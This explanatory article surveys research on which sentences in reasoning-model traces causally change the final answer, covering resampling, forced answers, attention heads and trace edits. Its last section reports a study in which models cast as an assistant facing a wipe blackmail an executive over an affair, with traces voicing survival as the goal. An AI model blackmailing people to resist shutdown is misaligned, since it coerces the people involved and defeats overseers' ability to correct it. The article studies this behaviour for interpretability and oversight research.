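# Load-bearing steps and mid-trace revisions in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

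## What does it mean for a written step to decide an answer?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers a question. Its trace is the text between the question and the final answer. On a mathematics problem, the model typically restates the question, chooses a plan, calculates, checks its results, and sometimes drops what it has written and tries something else. A revision is a point where the model questions, abandons or replaces an earlier step.

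A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and some safety researchers want to read traces to catch unwanted behaviour. This works only if the written steps affect the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, warn that a step with no causal effect on the answer can mislead readers about the model's computation. A step is load-bearing if removing or replacing it substantially changes the probability of the final answer. It is low-influence if altering it barely changes the answer under a stated test. The test has to be stated because several are in use, and the same sentence can be load-bearing under one and low-influence under another.

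### How a trace comes about

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts this in a formula:

yₜ ~ π( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the model, which reinforcement learning papers call the policy. Everything to the right of the bar is input when the model samples the next token. An early sentence can therefore affect an answer thousands of tokens later, either because the model still uses that sentence when it answers or because the sentence changed what the model wrote in between.

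The model samples tokens at random, so one question yields many different traces. A rollout is a single sampled continuation, from the question or from a chosen point in a trace, through to a final answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and picked ten hard ones that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces they then studied averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

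A question, then, determines a probability for each possible answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write this probability as a sum over all the traces the model might produce, where each term is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer given that trace. There are far too many traces to compute the sum, but one can estimate parts of it by sampling. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is therefore an inadequate basis for causal claims. Saying that a step decided the answer has to mean that the step changed the probabilities of the possible answers.

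### How models learn to write traces

In outcome-based training, the reward depends on the final answer, not the content of the trace. This training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer by comparing a number, running a test suite or calling a theorem prover.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of 16 rollouts. A rule-based checker gives each one a reward r for a correct answer, plus a reward of equal weight for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their assigned places. The algorithm then converts each reward into an "advantage", which compares a rollout with the rest of its group:

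Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 rollouts keep to the format and 4 of them are correct. The format reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones. A limit restricts how far one update may move the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference version. If all 16 rollouts are correct, or none is, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

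GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a response, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. A correct trace may contain one calculation that decided the answer and two paragraphs that led nowhere, and GRPO reinforces both equally. *VeriGate* (2026) counts this lack of credit for single steps among the method's main weaknesses. Training can favor a useful kind of step over a useless one only across many questions, when the useful kind appears more often in high-scoring traces. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that only a small fraction of token positions carries the useful signal, although the update covers all of them. The reward also has no term for whether the answer depended on the trace.

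Training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its traces also grew longer and contained more of the re-examination that DeepSeek-AI called an "aha moment".

The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a less pure case, because some of its training did target what the trace contained. DeepSeek-AI first trained it on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. A later stage added a safety reward that covered both the trace and the answer.

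A distilled model learns by imitation. Its developers train it to predict, token by token, traces that a larger reasoning model has written. It picks up its teacher's manner of writing, including "wait", but it gets no reinforcement learning of its own, so no reward has ever depended on whether its answers were right. Many of the experiments on traces used distilled models because they are freely available and cheap to run hundreds of times. Bogdan and colleagues did their main analysis on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues did part of theirs on a related model with 7 billion.

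Findings from distilled models may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning, though the question is open. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports work that compared how the two kinds of training change a model's internals. Imitation and distillation produced a whole set of new attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, activated far fewer.

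### The kinds of sentence in a trace

Researchers mostly split a trace into sentences and sort the sentences by function. Bogdan and colleagues use eight categories, adapted from earlier work, and had another language model assign the labels. The invented trace below contains all eight. The question is how many seats are usable in a hall that has 47 rows of 53 seats if 91 of the seats are broken.

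| No. | Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hall has 47 rows of 53 seats, and 91 seats are broken. | Problem setup |
| 2 | I'll work out the total first and then subtract the broken ones. | Planning |
| 3 | (a − b)(a + b) equals a² − b². | Fact retrieval |
| 4 | So 47 × 53 = 50² − 3² = 2,491. | Calculation |
| 5 | Wait, I'm not sure that I used that identity correctly. | Expressing uncertainty |
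| 6 | Checking another way: 47 × 50 = 2,350 and 47 × 3 = 141, which makes 2,491. | Checking |
| 7 | So the hall has 2,491 seats, and without the broken ones 2,400. | Summarising |
| 8 | The answer is 2,400. | Answering |

In the real traces, calculation was the most common kind, at 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval (20.1%), planning (15.5%) and expressions of uncertainty (14.0%), which include backtracking. Problem setup and the final answer were rare. The categories can overlap. Sentence 6 is both a check and a calculation, and sentence 7 also includes a subtraction. A label describes what a sentence appears to do, but the sentence-level experiments were designed to test whether the answer depends on it.

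### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary for an answer if the model would not have given that answer without it. It is sufficient if it can lead the model to that answer even when the other steps give little or no support. Necessity and sufficiency come in degrees, because the model gives any answer with some probability.

Zhao and colleagues measure both for single steps. They alter a step by shifting its numbers slightly, cut the trace off right after it, and make the model answer at once (a forced answer). Necessity is the difference that the alteration makes to the probability of the model's original answer when all the earlier steps are intact:

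necessity = P(original answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(original answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

Sufficiency is the same difference measured after also shifting the numbers in the earlier steps, so that the answer has to come more or less from that step alone.

Yu and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency differently, starting from definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Sufficiency is the probability that the whole trace would have turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Necessity applies to a single step. They replace the step with a corrupted version, let a model write a new continuation, and measure how often the correct answer is lost. Zhao and colleagues instead compare against the model's original answer, right or wrong, and have no text after the step. A wrong step that leads the model to a wrong answer is influential on Zhao and colleagues'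 measure, but Yu and colleagues would not test it, because they test only traces with correct answers. Percentages of "necessary steps" from the two papers therefore cannot be compared.

### Two routes to the same number

The trace about the hall derives 2,491 twice, in sentence 4 and in sentence 6. If we cut the trace after sentence 6 and forced an answer, a small model that is bad at multiplying unless it writes out the working might give 2,400 in 98% of attempts. If we deleted either sentence 4 or sentence 6, the rate would still be 98%, because the other sentence would supply 2,491. If we deleted both, the rate would drop to 10%.

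Tested one at a time, each sentence has an effect of zero. Together they have an effect of 88 percentage points. It would be a mistake to conclude from the single deletions that the model had no use for the written multiplication. It needed one copy and had two. (With sentence 7 left in place it would have had three, and even the double deletion would have shown nothing.)

The literature on causation calls this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) repeats the standard example of a victim hit by two fatal shots at once. In a related case, called preemption, the first cause keeps a second one from operating. In a trace, for example, if we remove sentence 4 and let the model continue, it may do the multiplication in another way that it would not otherwise have written down. In both cases, the simple test of removing one cause fails,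 and philosophers have no complete fix. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, notes that the exact meaning of the two concepts tends to remain elusive, and argues that the two main formal theories in his tradition both violate a principle they should respect.

One partial remedy is the sufficiency measure of Zhao and colleagues, which can detect the effect of sentence 6 because it corrupts the numbers in sentence 4 before testing whether sentence 6 makes a difference. Another is to divide the credit among the steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures of AI agents back to single actions, uses the Shapley value, an average of what a step adds over all combinations of the other steps. Sentence 4 adds 88 points if sentence 6 is absent and nothing if it is present, which averages to 44. The same is true of sentence 6, so the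 two shares sum to the full effect of 88 points. Gao (2023) had earlier suggested this method for reasoning traces in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, and a reader objected that it treats the parts as if they could come in any order, which fits language models badly. The objection has some force, because "checking another way" makes little sense when there was no first way. Bogdan and colleagues concede that their analyses do not fully deal with independent sufficient causes.

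### Total and direct effects

The remaining distinction concerns the text that comes after the step. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in recovery between treated and untreated patients when they take aspirin as they normally would. Its direct effect is the difference when aspirin intake is held fixed.

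In a trace, the later sentences correspond to the aspirin. To estimate a sentence's total effect, an experimenter changes it and lets the model rewrite everything after it. To estimate the direct effect, the experimenter changes the sentence but holds the later text fixed. Sentence 2, the plan, could have a large total effect, since another plan might have led to different calculations and different mistakes. Its direct effect on the answer is probably close to zero, because the model can read 2,400 off sentences 3 to 8 whatever sentence 2 proposes.

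Pearl adds that, outside simple linear systems, the direct effect depends on the value at which the intermediate variable is held. In a trace, for example, if we delete sentence 4 and keep the rest, the answer does not change. If we instead cut the trace immediately after sentence 4 and force an answer, deleting sentence 4 removes the only copy of 2,491. Both procedures stop the later text from adapting to the deletion, the first by keeping it fixed and the second by removing it, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether sentence 4 decides the answer.

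### Influence and faithfulness

All of these quantities measure influence, meaning whether the answer changes when the text changes. They don't measure whether a step accurately describes the computation inside the model, which is usually called faithfulness. Hu and colleagues describe a lack of faithfulness as a divergence between the internal computation and the written reasoning.

A trace's faithfulness does not imply that it influences the answer, or vice versa. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. These traces were unfaithful because they left out something that had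 helped produce the answer. The researchers then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model tended to choose the hinted option, so the text influenced the answer even though it omitted the hint.

Conversely, if a model has already worked out 2,491 internally by the time it writes sentence 4, the sentence may be an accurate report, but deleting it may not change the answer.

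The subject here is influence, which is easier to measure than faithfulness. An experimenter can measure influence by changing the text and counting the resulting answers, without knowing how the model works internally. Judging faithfulness requires independent evidence of what the model computed.

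## Which sentences change where a trace ends up?

One way to find influential sentences in a trace is to estimate the probability of each possible answer after every sentence and see which sentences change those probabilities. Bogdan and colleagues did this for 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. They call a sentence a "thought anchor" if it has an outsized effect on the answer or on the reasoning that follows.

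One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and a zero at the front of a number doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. The correct trace starts with the wrong answer and then turns. These are its main stations, in paraphrase and with the original numbering, which begins at 0:

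| No. | Content of the sentence |
|---|---|
| 8 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. |
| 9 | Wait, is that always so? |
| 11 | So the number has 20 bits. |
| 12 | But wait, I should convert the number to make sure, or see if a leading zero matters. |
| 13 | Alternatively, I could work out the decimal value and see how many bits that takes. |
| 33 | The decimal value is 419,430. |
| 41 | That is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it takes 19 bits. |
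| 44 | The two results disagree. |
| 66 | Perhaps leading zeros don't count. |

Several of these sentences look like the turning point. Sentences 9 and 12 express doubt about the model's own reasoning, 13 changes the method, 41 reaches 19 for the first time, and 44 points out the conflict.

### Tokens or sentences

In an earlier study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for turning points at the finer scale of single tokens. They had a model regenerate the rest of its text many times from a given token to find tokens where another choice leads to a different outcome.

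Reasoning traces have so many tokens that running rollouts from each one takes a great deal of compute. With 100 rollouts from every position, an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' set would need about 420,000 rollouts by token and about 14,400 by sentence. In a summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar add that a sentence often expresses a single proposition, which makes it a plausible unit of reasoning. But testing by sentence loses detail. If sentence 13 changed where the trace ended up, the test cannot show whether its opening word, "Alternatively", had already done so.

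### Forcing an answer after each sentence

The older way to score a sentence is to compare forced answers. Bogdan and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, appended the start of a final-answer statement, and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the distance between the answer distributions just before and just after it.

They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers a, it is

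D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose a model's answers are 80% right and 20% wrong with a sentence in place, and 50% right and 50% wrong without it. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the sentence first, so

D = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The order matters, because swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.19. A high score means that a sentence substantially changed the distribution of answers, for better or worse. A sentence that lowered the share of right answers from 50% to 20% would also score 0.22.

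Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, which makes sense because a calculation often puts the number that the model needs into the text. But Bogdan and colleagues report that forced answers miss the importance of sentence 13 entirely. When the model has just written that sentence, the trace contains a calculation that ends in 20 and none that ends in 19, and a model that has to answer at once can't carry out its new plan. Other measures that rely on forced answers, including Zhao and colleagues' True Thinking Score, may miss the importance of such sentences too.

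### Letting the model write the rest again

Resampling gives a plan time to take effect because the model continues reasoning until it reaches a final answer. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues compare 100 rollouts that start right after it with 100 that start right before it, in which the model writes a substitute and then everything that follows. The sentence's resampling importance is the KL divergence between the final-answer distributions of the two sets.

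This measure underrates predictable sentences because most of the substitutes it compares them with have the same meaning. Suppose that at some point the model makes the same statement in 90% of rollouts, and that it answers correctly 80% of the time if it makes the statement and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Just before the statement, its accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Keeping the statement raises accuracy only from 74% to 80%, for a score of about 0.01 nats, although accuracy is 60 percentage points higher with the statement than without it.

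Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the substitutes that differ in meaning. They pass the original and the substitute through an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A substitute counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of originals and substitutes in the data. This gives the counterfactual importance of a sentence Sᵢ:

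importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Here A is the final answer when Sᵢ stays, A′ is the final answer when the model writes a substitute Tᵢ, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". In the example, the filter would discard the 90% of substitutes that repeat the statement. The score would then compare 20% and 80% accuracy, giving 0.83 nats.

The filter also discards data. In the example, it would leave ten of the 100 rollouts, and an accuracy of 20% from ten rollouts has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten different substitutes remain.

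### Why plans outrank calculations

Ranking sentence types by counterfactual importance nearly reverses the earlier order. Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. Statements of the problem scored moderate to high, checks scored lower, and final-answer sentences scored lowest. Bogdan and colleagues found similar differences between sentence types in a second distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

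In the trace about 66666, the share of rollouts that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, a stretch that includes both sentences in which the model wrote "wait". It rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues list five substitutes that the model wrote for this sentence. In the two that led to the right answer, the model proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step. In one of the three that led to a wrong answer, the model noted that the first digit is 0110 in binary. This fact explains why the answer is 19, but the model didn't go on to use it.

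Once the trace contains a plan to work out the decimal value, the rest is close to routine. If we replaced the sentence that completes the sum with an unrelated remark, the model would probably complete the sum one sentence later, because the plan and the partial results are still in the text. The final answers would hardly change, so the calculation would get a low score even though the answer depends on its result. With forced answers, we would expect the first sentence that states 19 to get the credit and the plan to get none.

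Forced answers show where in the text an answer becomes available, while resampling captures a sentence's total effect and shows where the model might have taken a different path. Resampling does not show that the model could do without the calculations. Testing that would require keeping their content out of the rest of the trace. Macar and colleagues later measured how persistently a model restores such content, which they call resilience.

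The filter may also lower the scores of calculations. Embedding models of this kind are not very sensitive to digits, so the filter could easily treat "6 × 4096 = 24,576" and the same line with a wrong product as having the same meaning. It would then discard the rollouts in which the model calculated differently, which are the ones needed to tell whether the calculation mattered. Bogdan and colleagues found that substitutes for calculations differed in meaning less often than substitutes for plans. Part of that difference must be real, since arithmetic leaves less room for variation than a choice of method, but the similarity score cannot distinguish a repeated calculation from an incorrect one.

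### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects the text that follows it. For an early sentence Sᵢ and a later sentence F, Bogdan and colleagues calculate

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | Sᵢ replaced by something different)

F "appears" in a rollout if any sentence in that rollout has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with F. A positive value means Sᵢ makes F more likely, and a negative value means it makes F less likely.

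One example is an incorrect trace for a problem about a book with 488 numbered pages. The task is to find how many more 4s than 8s the printer needs for the page numbers. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence that starts the count by 0.39. Later, subtracting 98 from 187 to get 89 raised the probability of a remark that the difference seems large by 0.24, and that remark raised the probability of a decision to recheck each step by 0.32.

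Near the end, the model wrote "wait" once more and rechecked the 4s in the hundreds place. That sentence raised the probability of a later confirmation by 0.43 and of the closing statement of the answer by 0.41. But the recheck corrected nothing, because the hundreds place was already right. The error was in the units place, where the model had counted 48 fours instead of 49, so the answer should have been 90.

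### Attention heads that single out sentences

Resampling uses only the model's outputs. Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads. When a model computes the next token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and tokens with more weight contribute more to that head's output. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads.

For each head, the researchers averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones at least four sentences away. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. They measured this concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the rest, and called the most concentrated heads "receiver heads".

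A head's kurtosis is fairly stable across problems. Across all heads, kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated with kurtosis on the other half at r = .67. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to favor the same sentences. The average correlation between pairs of these heads was .60, but it was .45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and checking sentences, and little to calculations. This matches the resampling results for plans and uncertainty, but not for checks, which had low counterfactual importance, possibly because they restate what the model is about to rely on without altering it. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives. Late sentences share a fixed total of attention with more text, but they are also closer to the sentences that attend to them.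 Bogdan and colleagues looked for signs that this invalidated their findings and found none, but they made only a minimal correction for it.

To test whether receiver heads are specific to reasoning models, Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B, which was not trained on reasoning traces. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. The Llama model showed no such difference from its base version, and the researchers call the conclusion somewhat tenuous.

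They also disabled either receiver heads or the same number of other heads in the same layers, and measured accuracy on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1%, and disabling 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. Accuracy was 48.8% with 256 receiver heads disabled and 52.7% with 256 other heads disabled. With 512 disabled, it was 27.7% against 37.3%, a statistically significant difference (p = .02). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the difference was clear only when more than a quarter of all the heads were disabled.

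### Hiding a sentence from the rest of the trace

High attention to a sentence doesn't prove that it had an effect, so Bogdan and colleagues ran a causal test. They blocked attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and ran the model over the original trace. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions for each later token with and without the block, took logarithms, and averaged over the tokens of each later sentence. Because the later text stays the same, this attention suppression comes closer than resampling to measuring a sentence's direct effect.

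In the trace about 66666, the decision to double-check in sentence 12 had a strong effect on sentence 43, where the model compares its new result of 19 with its earlier 20, and on sentence 66, where it suggests that leading zeros don't count. Resampling showed that sentence 12 didn't make the right answer more likely, but it seems to have shaped how the model later explained its mistake. The receiver heads pick out different sentences, including 20, 34, 42 and 46, which mostly start a new piece of work, such as computing the decimal value or returning to the conflict with 20 bits.

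The methods partly agree on particular sentences. Attention suppression and resampling gave correlated estimates of one sentence's effect on another in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean rank correlation of .20. The mean was .34 for sentences fewer than five apart. A sentence's receiver-head score correlated at .22 with its average effect on later sentences under resampling.

Bogdan and colleagues consider the first two correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. The consistent sign across traces supports their view. But a rank correlation of .20 means that the two rankings share about 4% of their variance, and one of .34 about 12%. That is too little to use one method in place of another to judge a particular sentence. The methods agree more on which kinds of sentence matter, except for checks. Suppression may also make a model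 behave abnormally, because its training never includes text with a sentence hidden from it.

### Ten problems and two distilled models

Bogdan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and their sample is small. They also deliberately chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, where many sentences could change the outcome. If the model always solved a problem, its answers would hardly vary and every sentence would score close to zero. The study therefore shows which kinds of sentence have more influence when the outcome is uncertain, but not how often a trace contains an anchor. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which also estimates importance by resampling from each step, finds that consequential steps are relatively rare.

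The ranking may also be specific to mathematics. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a report on a five-day course project, applied the same techniques to legal reasoning and also found anchors, but mainly among sentences that retrieve facts. Such a short project is limited evidence, but the result is plausible because the answer to a legal question may depend on which facts or rules the model brings up.

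*Thought Anchors* studies two models, both distilled, so its experiments can't show whether reinforcement learning would give more weight to the sentences that earn rewards or leave the pattern unchanged.

### Cheaper estimates within a single trace

Thousands of rollouts per trace are too many for routine use. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid them by analyzing a single finished trace. They estimate how much each part of the trace contributed to the probability of each later part, without generating new text.

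Their method, AttriCoT, has three steps. They split the question and the model's output into units, such as sentences. They remove one unit at a time and run the model once over what remains, recording the average log probability per token of every later unit. Finally, they fit a structural causal model, a set of equations that each describe how one quantity depends on its causes. For an output unit yₜ the equation is

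log P(yₜ | earlier units) ≈ γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ · [xₛ present] + Σ_τ β_τₜ · [y_τ present]

The xₛ are units of the question and the y_τ are earlier units of the output. A bracket equals 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if the researchers removed it. The coefficients are the importance scores. If removing the sentence with the decimal value lowers the log probability of "it takes 19 bits" by 0.7, that sentence has a score of about 0.7. Scoring a trace of 144 sentences takes about 150 runs over existing text, compared with 14,400 newly written continuations.

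Wei and colleagues tested the scores on four open models and five sets of questions. They removed each method's highest-ranked units, up to 20% of those available, and measured how far the log probability of the later unit dropped. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's rankings produced drops 3% to 19% larger, depending on the model, than the better of two versions of Bogdan and colleagues' attention suppression. Rankings from asking a language model which units mattered did clearly worse. On logic puzzles, attention suppression did slightly better for one of the models.

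The test somewhat favors AttriCoT because it measures the loss of log probability after a removal, which is almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. It shows that the scores describe how the model responds to deletions in a fixed text, but not that they identify the sentences that determined where the trace went. For example, once the trace contains 419,430 and 19, deleting the plan in sentence 13 would probably barely change the final answer's log probability.

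A linear equation also adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent overdetermination, where either of two steps would be enough on its own, as in the trace about the hall that derives 2,491 twice. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of units, which took twice the computation and improved the results only slightly. They acknowledge that linear equations are limited in what they can express and that this is a weakness of the method.

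The scores let Wei and colleagues examine how much a model relies on the wording of the question, which answer-based measures leave out. The question's relative importance was high at the start of the output, declined, and rose again in the middle or later part. This second peak came later on harder problems. They interpret it as the model returning to the question to verify an answer it has found, which they plan to corroborate but have not yet done so.

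### Predicting importance from activations

Another way to reduce computation is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. Computing importance scores for the training examples takes a lot of computation, but the trained probe can then score new sentences with almost no extra computation. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can reliably identify important sentences, as judged by resampling-based scores, with many orders of magnitude less computation.

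In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes for a different quantity, which is whether a step can be removed. They call a step important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer when they drop it from the trace. Their probes could predict this before the model had written any later steps, and the internal representations of different models largely agreed on which steps were important. These results don't necessarily carry over to counterfactual importance, since a plan that changed where the trace ended up might still be removable once the model has carried it out.

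*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* concludes from the success of its probes that importance scores reflect properties of the model's computation and are not artifacts of the measurement. But a simpler explanation needs to be ruled out, which is that a probe could predict importance to some extent just by recognising plans, since plans tend to score higher than calculations. Bogdan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise their eight sentence types from activations, and it did so fairly well, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.71.

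Two findings suggest that sentence type is not the whole explanation. Nikankin and colleagues found that activations held more information about a step's importance than the tokens of the trace did. If a probe picked up only sentence type, the text should have worked about as well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested how well importance can be judged from the text alone, starting with two self-checking steps in a geometry problem that look equally important on the page. A language model acting as judge failed to identify the consequential steps precisely. Models that the researchers trained for the task did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones.

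## What happens when the model can restore a removed step?

If a researcher deletes "47 × 53 = 2,491" from the trace about the hall and lets the model continue, the model may redo the multiplication and still answer 2,400. Inserting a false sentence can also leave the answer unchanged, because the model may correct it. An unchanged answer after one edit therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the idea.

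Nikankin and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed or altered single steps and left the rest of the trace in place. They learned little from the edits, which they attribute to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes an extreme case in which a strong model evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from whichever step it resumes. The answer depends logically on the value of each subexpression, but the model always computes that value correctly, so resampling assigns the step no importance.

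### How models recover from foreign text

Reasoning models are good at recovering from edits to their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open models at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a trace on another subject. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. For most models and edits, at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer on nearly all the problems. However, the researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the models were likely to recover.

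Models often began to recover by expressing doubt. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose immediately after an edit and fell back within about five sentences. A model could write "wait" even after a correct step from another model, then confirm the step and move on.

Paraphrasing was the exception. When another language model reworded the trace up to the chosen point, it kept the content but removed much of the hedging. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences, and its accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. To test this, they added "Wait" after each edit on logic problems. This raised the share of problems answered correctly in a majority of attempts by 7 to 21 percentage points when the edit was the opening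 of an unrelated trace, but by at most about three points after the other edits.

Models can recover without recognizing that someone has tampered with the trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four recent open models and asked them which ones had changed. Accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. Without a warning that the trace might have changed, the models did no better than chance. They were about as good at detecting changes in another model's trace as in their own.

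Once the models knew that the researchers had inserted an irrelevant sentence, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with a few percent for a deleted or paraphrased step. This suggests that models mostly react to text that is wrong or out of place, rather than to foreign text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might react to tampering that it cannot report when asked.

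### Keeping an idea out of the trace

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues developed a way to handle ideas that the model restores after they are removed. They have the model rewrite the trace from the target sentence onward, then search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity exceeds the median in their data, they count the idea as restored. They then have the model rewrite the trace from the point where the idea returned, and search again. They stop when the idea does not return or when they reach a maximum number of rounds. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds its content survives.

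This procedure yields a stricter version of counterfactual importance, which they call counterfactual++ importance. The ordinary measure requires only that the immediate substitute differ in meaning from the original sentence (Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ). The stricter measure requires every later sentence to differ from it as well:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model chooses option B in 60% of rollouts if a certain idea appears in its trace and in 20% if it doesn't. Suppose also that when we replace the sentence expressing the idea, the model writes the idea again later in 80% of rollouts. The rate of B after the replacement is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. Compared with the original 60%, this gives an ordinary importance of 0.013 nats. Keeping the idea out of the trace entirely lowers the rate to 20%, which gives a stricter importance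 of 0.33 nats, about 25 times as much.

The stricter measure has two weaknesses. It covers only the text from position i onward, so an earlier sentence with the same content stays in the trace and may still have an effect. It also selects rollouts by what the model writes later, and rollouts in which an idea never returns may differ from the others in other ways too.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

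Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a fictional scenario from earlier Anthropic research. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and learns from the company's emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their traces often include statements like "My primary goal is survival", which makes self-preservation look like the motive.

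The researchers took 20 traces from each of four open reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Other language models judged whether each final response was blackmail and labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Johnson, making a plan or stating a wish to survive.

Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly the same for all these kinds of sentence, but the stricter measure differed between them. Statements of self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, this is a shift of two to four percentage points, which is hard to tell from noise with 100 rollouts. Planning sentences had higher importance, and Macar and colleagues report that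 critical ones were also hard to remove.

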